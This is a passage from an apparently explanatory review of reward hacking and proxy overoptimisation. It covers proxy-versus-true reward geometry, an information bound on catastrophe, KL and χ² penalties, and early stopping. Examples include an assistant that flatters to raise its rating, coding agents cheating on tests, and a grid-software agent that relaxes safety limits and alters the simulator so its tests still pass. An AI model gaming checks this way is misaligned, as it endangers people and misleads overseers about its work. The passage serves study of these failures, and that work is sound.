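| Path meets a face | 1 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Path reaches a corner | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

At first, most of the improvement comes from answering more often, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once the assistant always answers, it can raise the proxy further only by flattering.

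The true reward can fall after a turn only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are about 38 and 11 degrees. If the true reward were x + 0.1y instead, the first angle would be about 6 degrees, and the true reward would rise all the way to the corner. A proxy can therefore be wrong and still be safe to maximise if it is close enough to the true reward. How close it must be depends on the shape of the polytope.

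A path usually meets many faces, which block more and more of the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, as a result, each new stretch raises the proxy no faster than the one before. The angle between the proxy and the perpendicular therefore shrinks, so true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

#### Jumps between corners

A fully optimised policy can change abruptly when the proxy changes slightly. Suppose the rating gives flattery a weight of −0.01. Full optimisation then produces an assistant that never flatters and earns a true reward of 1. If the weight is 0.01 instead, full optimisation produces an assistant that always flatters and earns a true reward of 0.5. Any policy between these two earns almost the same proxy reward, but the maximum is at one of the two extremes.

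Karwowski and colleagues show the same effect in an environment with two states and two actions. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward exceeds a critical value, training turns the other way at the edge and ends at a different corner.

The example also shows that more thorough optimisation can lower the true reward substantially while barely raising the proxy. With a flattery weight of 0.01, the path meets the face at a proxy reward of 1.005 and a true reward of 0.75. Continuing to the corner raises the proxy to 1.01 and lowers the true reward to 0.5. A weak optimiser might stop at the face because the remaining proxy gain is only 0.5%, while a stronger one would continue to the corner. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave the traffic agent finer actions.

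Greater capability could also add corners. If a larger network can carry out a policy that a smaller one can't, and that policy earns even slightly more proxy reward, it becomes the best available policy under the proxy, however much it differs from the smaller network's best policy. Such abrupt changes could produce the phase transitions that Pan and colleagues reported. Karwowski and colleagues did not test this, because they made every policy available and varied only how strongly the agent optimised the proxy.

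#### How often does the true reward fall?

To estimate how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with or without a cliff along one edge. Others were trees of branching choices, or networks of up to 512 states with random connections. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it with a second random reward in varying proportions.

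They then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, using two methods. One gave the agent a gradually shrinking bonus for acting at random. The other made the agent choose actions with a high proxy value more and more reliably. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward fell from its peak. In most of the other runs shown in their examples, it only rose.

This figure shows that a fall doesn't require a specially chosen environment or proxy. It doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail, because designers don't pick their rewards at random, and the percentage depends on how similar the proxies are to the true reward. It also counts every fall, however slight. The environments were small enough for the researchers to compute the policies directly, so the runs don't reflect how hard it is for a neural network to find a good policy.

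#### Short-sighted agents

Karwowski and colleagues also report that the falls were less severe for short-sighted agents, which give little weight to later rewards. An example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) suggests one reason. In it, an agent can pursue a terminal goal, which people value for itself, or remain at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the terminal goal. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a small reward for being at the instrumental goal.

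Suppose reaching the terminal goal earns 100 points, after which the agent earns nothing for about 1,000 steps before it can try again. The proxy wrongly gives 5 points for each step at the instrumental goal. Because 5 points per step is far more than 100 points every 1,000 steps, an agent that maximises its long-run average proxy reward will stay at the instrumental goal forever and earn zero true reward.

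A short-sighted agent can avoid this trap. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, staying at the instrumental goal is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points, so the agent goes for the 100 points instead. At 99%, staying is worth 500 points, so the agent stays. Planning further ahead makes the agent useless in this case, even though the error in the proxy is small.

Short-sightedness would be a disadvantage if the terminal goal were many steps away. An agent that discounts each step by 10% values 100 points at only 0.5 points if they are 50 steps away, so it might never head for the goal.

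### How much information does a perfect maximiser need?

The theory so far mostly concerns whether the true reward falls, and by how much. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when an extremely capable agent must cause a catastrophe. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the proxy depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

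In this setting, an incompetent agent is fairly safe. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and stays down. But a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to increase that reward, and few such worlds would be good for people.

Marklund and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy penalises outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Designers could correct the proxy to prevent this failure, but they can't list every possible failure in advance.

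#### The bound

The theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent's expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold. In bits, this is

information ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

The three quantities are:

- v, the safety threshold, on a scale where the true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.
- u, a reference value based on what the agent would achieve by maximising a reward that contains no information about people's preferences. It is the expected true reward from the best such choice, plus half the standard deviation.
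- p, the attainability of the most attainable outcome. This is the probability that a capable agent could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability v and one that does so with probability u. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, it is

0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

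If even the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, 1/p is one million, and the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information for the agent's expected true reward to reach 0.5.

The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If they sort all outcomes into a million groups and only one group turns out to be attainable, the agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be reasonably safe, the proxy must therefore rank a good outcome highest within a large share of the groups. Each group requires 2.33 bits on average, and what the designers specify about one group doesn't help with the others.

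The table shows how the minimum changes when the safety threshold stays at 0.5.

| Attainability (p) | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 bits | 23 bits | 40 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 737 bits | 2,329 bits | 3,984 bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.74 million bits | 2.33 million bits | 3.98 million bits |

The required information depends far more on how hard outcomes are to attain than on the reference value. It increases by a factor of ten when outcomes become ten times harder to attain, but only by about 70% when arbitrary outcomes become ten times worse, from 0.01 to 0.001.

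#### Is that a lot of information?

Although 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes of data, it is a lot of human feedback. A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.33 million comparisons if they had no other source of information. But many reward models start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text about what people like and dislike. Information from any source counts in the theorem, so comparisons may not have to supply most of it.

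Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to specify millions or billions of them.

The first of these figures may be too high for this purpose. By their own account, the expression in brackets grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe one in full. Describing one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes takes 1,000 bits, but if one outcome in 1,024 is safe, narrowing the choice to the safe ones takes only 10 bits. The requirement becomes enormous only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or attainability is extremely low.

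#### The assumption of independent rewards

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. For example, telling the agent that a blackout in one city is bad would not help it judge a blackout in another. This assumption is unrealistic, since people's preferences follow patterns, and reward models work only because they can learn some of those patterns.

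Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to a limited form of generalisation. They sort outcomes into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, and the rewards of different categories are independent. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable category.

Suppose each category contains 1,000 outcomes, and each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million. If their attainability is independent, a capable agent can reach at least one of them in about one environment in 1,000. The minimum then drops from 2.33 million bits to about 2,330.

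Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation would probably not help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the agent can reach either all the outcomes in a category or none of them, the category is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the minimum stays at 2.33 million bits. Their conclusion therefore depends on this assumption as well as the theorem. The assumption is plausible for narrow categories of nearly identical outcomes, but less so for broad ones, such as all the ways of keeping a power grid running safely, because an agent that can't use one method may be able to use another. If a category of equally good outcomes were attainable in half of all environments, the minimum would be less than 5 bits.

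The extension also rules out generalisation between categories, but a reward model that has learned that people dislike injury can apply this to many otherwise different situations. Marklund and colleagues leave such cases to future work, so nobody yet knows how much information a proxy would need under realistic patterns of preference.

The theorem also assumes that the set of outcomes an agent can bring about contains no information about which ones people prefer. But people have shaped the world to suit themselves, which probably makes some good outcomes easier to reach. In addition, the theorem applies only to proxies that grade outcomes. A proxy that rewarded the agent for taking no action would make it harmless but useless, and would need very little information about people's preferences.

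The bound is an average over the environments and preferences that the designers consider possible, so it doesn't imply that every poorly specified agent will cause a catastrophe. It also doesn't apply directly to current language models. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, which may not be maximising any reward when people use it.

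#### A revised definition of catastrophe

The reference value u also raises a problem of definition. In their March paper, Marklund and colleagues called an agent's performance catastrophic if it fell below a certain threshold. The threshold lies between u, which comes from competent pursuit of an unrelated goal, and a higher value, the best an agent could expect without any information about its environment or people's preferences. "Catastrophic" is a reasonable label only if an agent competently pursuing an unrelated goal would do terrible damage, which depends on the environment.

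In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund and colleagues replaced both reference values. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a future unrelated to people's preferences. Specifically, they use the simplest probability distribution over futures that is independent of the true reward, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

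They illustrate the idea with Minecraft, a game in which players build structures out of blocks. A person has spent a long time building a city and is deciding whether to deploy an AI assistant. The baseline value is the value of the city as the person keeps improving it. A very short program could fill the world with random blocks or only air, and either way there would be no city. The orthogonal value therefore reflects the loss of everything the person has built.

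This is still much better than the worst case. If the person is terrified of spiders, a malicious agent might build a city of giant spiders, but an agent with an unrelated goal would be very unlikely to. Marklund and colleagues chose the orthogonal value because they are concerned with agents that do harm as a side effect rather than deliberately.

Their definition also measures the degree of a catastrophe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

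performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In a small example grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the difference, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. One that achieves 7.7 has also done harm, but its performance is only about 0.01-catastrophic, closer to a robot knocking over a vase. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares a policy with a single base policy, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

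The new definition has weaknesses too. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, although Marklund and colleagues expect the Minecraft argument to hold for all common languages. The definition is also meaningful only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, which might not be true in a world that was already terrible.

The change in definition doesn't affect the mathematics of the information bound, so the 2.33-million-bit figure still follows from the March theorem's assumptions. But that theorem's threshold lies between the old reference values. Whether an agent below that threshold would also be catastrophic under the new definition depends on the baseline and orthogonal values in its environment.

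## Does limiting capability keep the gap small?

Limiting an agent's capability can prevent the worst losses of true reward, but it also gives up some of the benefit of training. To choose a good limit, designers need to know something about how the proxy differs from the true reward, which is often what they are least sure of.

The crudest way to limit capability is to remove an ability. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from coding agents, for instance, the agents almost stopped cheating, but their ordinary performance also fell. Other methods leave the agent's abilities alone and restrict how far training can change its policy.

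### Stopping training early

If designers could measure the true reward cheaply, they could stop training when it peaked. Karwowski and colleagues devised a rule for designers who can't do this but can put an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. As in their geometric account of why the true reward falls, the angle shows how much the two rewards disagree. The rule has four steps:

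1. Find the change to the policy that raises the proxy reward fastest.
2. Divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved, which is the change in how often the agent takes each action in each state.
3. Compare the result with sin θ times the maximum rate, meaning the gain per unit of distance if nothing blocked the proxy's own direction.
4. If the result is smaller, stop. Otherwise, make the change and repeat.

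If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further from the direction of training. Once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, training would lower at least one true reward that the designers consider possible. This condition is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ, which is where the sine comes from.

The invented assistant answers with probability x and flatters with probability y. The proxy is x + 0.2y and the true reward is x − 0.5y. Once the assistant always answers, more flattery raises the proxy at 20% of the maximum rate. The angle between the rewards is about 38 degrees, and 20% is below sin 38°, which is 0.62, so designers who knew the angle would stop training there. The true reward would be 0.70, compared with 0.50 after full training.

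If the designers wrongly assumed a limit of 10 degrees, the threshold would be 17%, and training would continue all the way to 0.50. Assuming too high a limit can also stop training too early. If the true reward were x + 0.1y and the designers still assumed 38 degrees, they would stop at 1.06 instead of reaching 1.10 at the end.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that if θ is large enough, the true reward never falls before the stopping point. They also prove that if the proxy reward rises more and more slowly per unit of distance, the policy at that point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy along the training path. Otherwise, the rule may stop training too soon, but it still prevents a fall in true reward. If θ is too small, the result can be as bad as training without a stopping rule.

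In their small simulated environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. The table shows what they gave up by using the rule when they varied optimisation pressure by giving the agent a bonus for acting at random.

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Ordinary grid | 29% | 21% |
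| Tree of choices | 20% | 10% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |

These losses are large because the rule stops early enough to prevent a fall in every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only 19.3% of runs, so stopping early could not help in the rest. Among the runs where it fell, a fitted line suggests that stopping early helped on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible true reward. This is a rough guide, because the line explained only 23% of the variation.

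The rule is also hard to apply to large systems. An environment with 20 states and five actions has about 95 trillion policies that never act at random, so Karwowski and colleagues approximated the path even in their small environments. Designers would also have to estimate θ, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. The rule is most useful when a fall in true reward would be much worse than missing an improvement.

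### Penalising distance from the starting policy

Language model developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the starting policy. They hope the reward model stays accurate for outputs like those the starting policy would write.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping early.

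The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. A designer who saw only the proxy scores would have thought the penalty had improved the policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be especially sensitive to their training settings. They trained with PPO, whose built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

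Later tests on language models give mixed results on how much the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave verdicts without writing out its reasoning. As measured by a stronger judge, reward hacking was similar with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

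*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results. Unrestricted training usually improved only modestly on the starting policy, while a KL penalty worked fairly well. Gradient regularisation, which steers training towards policies where small changes have little effect on the objective, usually did even better.

The more favourable result doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. The researchers searched for the best strength of each method, and a well-chosen penalty can beat an unrestricted run that has trained for too long. Stopping the unrestricted run at the right moment might have worked just as well.

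A KL penalty can also preserve the starting policy's faults. Under an ideal penalty, two answers with the same proxy score keep the relative odds they had under the starting policy. So if a faulty checker accepts both correct answers and hacks, the proportion of hacks among accepted answers stays the same as before training.

A KL penalty does harm when training without it would have made hacks less common. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training made hacks less common than in the starting model. A strong KL penalty removed this improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

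### When a KL penalty fails completely

A KL penalty protects the true reward only if it makes badly overrated outputs expensive to reach. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number s,

e^(sx) × P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

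In words, the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise the error is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

Their proof constructs a policy that produces rare outputs with enormous errors slightly more often. It picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of an error above t to c/t, where c is a constant. A higher threshold makes these outputs rarer but their errors larger, so the average proxy reward still rises by about c or more. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

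For example, suppose c is 10 and the errors are independent of quality. Under the starting policy, the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold (t) | New share of outputs above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
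| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average proxy reward rises by about 15 points in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the light-tailed one. The average true reward doesn't change in either, because the policy selects outputs only for their errors. If the designers deduct 100 points per nat, the heavy-tailed policy in the last row would gain 15 points and lose 0.03 to the penalty, while the light-tailed one would gain 10 and lose about 1,000. Even a very strong penalty would therefore leave the heavy-tailed policy with a net gain.

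A KL penalty can work well when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the designers weaken the penalty. The proxy still overstates these gains.

#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify, but those scores are less relevant because no sensible starting policy generates random text.

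They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. That is very little reward for so much divergence, but a better search might find strings that Starling overrates more.

Light tails don't explain everything, because Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall with reward models of this general kind. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors in those models depended on quality. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with a variance of 1, and the proxy is exact except for ordinary outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. For these, it adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to ordinary outputs with lucky errors, so more selection can't push the average true reward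 above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better of the ordinary outputs need less luck.)

The theorem for heavy tails shows that harmful policies exist very close to the starting policy, but training may not find them. Designers can rule them out by capping the proxy reward, though this has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

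### Penalising the states an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues developed a different penalty from their definition of reward hacking, which judges an agent against a trusted base policy. If r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Each state and action has a ratio, which is how often the agent visits that state and takes that action divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the agent's own visits, minus one.

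Suppose the correlation is 0.8. An agent with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² divergence of 1 improves the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. For an agent with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 16, the lower bound is (2 − 2.4)/0.8 = −0.5, so it might have reduced the true reward. The theorem covers only agents whose actions the base policy has some chance of taking.

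Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL divergence because it penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily. If an agent raises the frequency of a rare situation from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the χ² divergence grows by about 100 but the KL divergence by only 0.7.

They also compare how often policies visit each state, whereas the usual KL penalty compares their choices in a given state. Small differences in choices can add up over many steps. Suppose a base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the new policy is on average 100 places to the right of where it started. The base policy ends up at least that far right in fewer than one run in 1,000. The slightly smaller insulin doses in the glucose simulator also did harm by adding up.

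An algorithm can't calculate these frequencies directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. They lowered the reward for behaviour that the network classified as distinctive of the agent, and alternated between training the network and training the agent.

The table shows median true reward, again over five seeds, for agents trained with and without penalties in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

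| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the very large losses. In traffic and glucose, the χ² penalty also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In COVID it achieved only 11%, and even the best penalty there, a KL penalty on states alone, achieved only 21%. The ordinary KL penalty on choices worked reasonably well in traffic but brought almost no improvement in the other two simulators.

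Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward, so these figures show each penalty at its best. Designers who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The theorem suggests a strength based on the correlation, but estimating the correlation also requires some measurements of the true reward.

The wrong penalty strength can lead to poor results, as the traffic runs on either side of a sharp threshold showed. Even at the best strength for the KL penalty on states alone, the traffic results had a median of −1,340 and a standard deviation of 22,600, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. The χ² penalties generally worked over a wider range of strengths.

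For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising choices and penalising states are equivalent. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small enough to be due to chance. The distinction between choices and states should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their early actions affect later situations.

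### Can a constrained agent beat an uninformed one?

Under Marklund and colleagues' information bound, an extremely capable agent may need an impractical amount of information about people's preferences to be safe. They also prove that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful with suitable constraints.

Their baseline is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or people's preferences. Several policies may tie for this position. The constrained agent starts by choosing among them at random, then adjusts the probabilities to maximise

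λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the random choice.

The agent knows its environment, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent picks a policy at random, and as λ grows it increasingly favours the policies with the highest proxy reward.

The theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law", mainly requires some chance that the tied policies differ in true reward once the environment and preferences are known. If this holds, then for any positive limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the agent beats the baseline.

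An invented example shows why moderate pressure can be best. An agent has 1,000 policies that look equally good in advance. In the actual environment, 500 of them lead to a good outcome and score 1 on both proxy and true reward. Another 499 achieve nothing and score 0 on both. The last one causes a disaster, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 2.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of disaster | Expected true reward |
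|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 97.8% | −0.96 |

At first, the agent mostly moves from useless policies to good ones, because there are so many good ones. Under high pressure, the disastrous policy's higher proxy reward outweighs its rarity. The expected proxy reward rises throughout, so the designers can't tell from it that they should stop near λ = 3.

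The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, so it doesn't solve this problem. It gives no method for finding either, and it doesn't show that designers can make their existing proxy suitable by constraining the agent. If a proxy ranks the available policies in the wrong order, any positive pressure makes the result worse.

The theorem guarantees only some improvement over the baseline, and that improvement could be tiny, although Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that constraining capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes".

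They acknowledge that constraints also limit how much good an agent can do. As an alternative, they suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, with the designers commenting on its behaviour and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. The information bound doesn't apply to this kind of agent because it assumes a proxy fixed in advance. However, they have not yet established when this approach would prevent a catastrophe.
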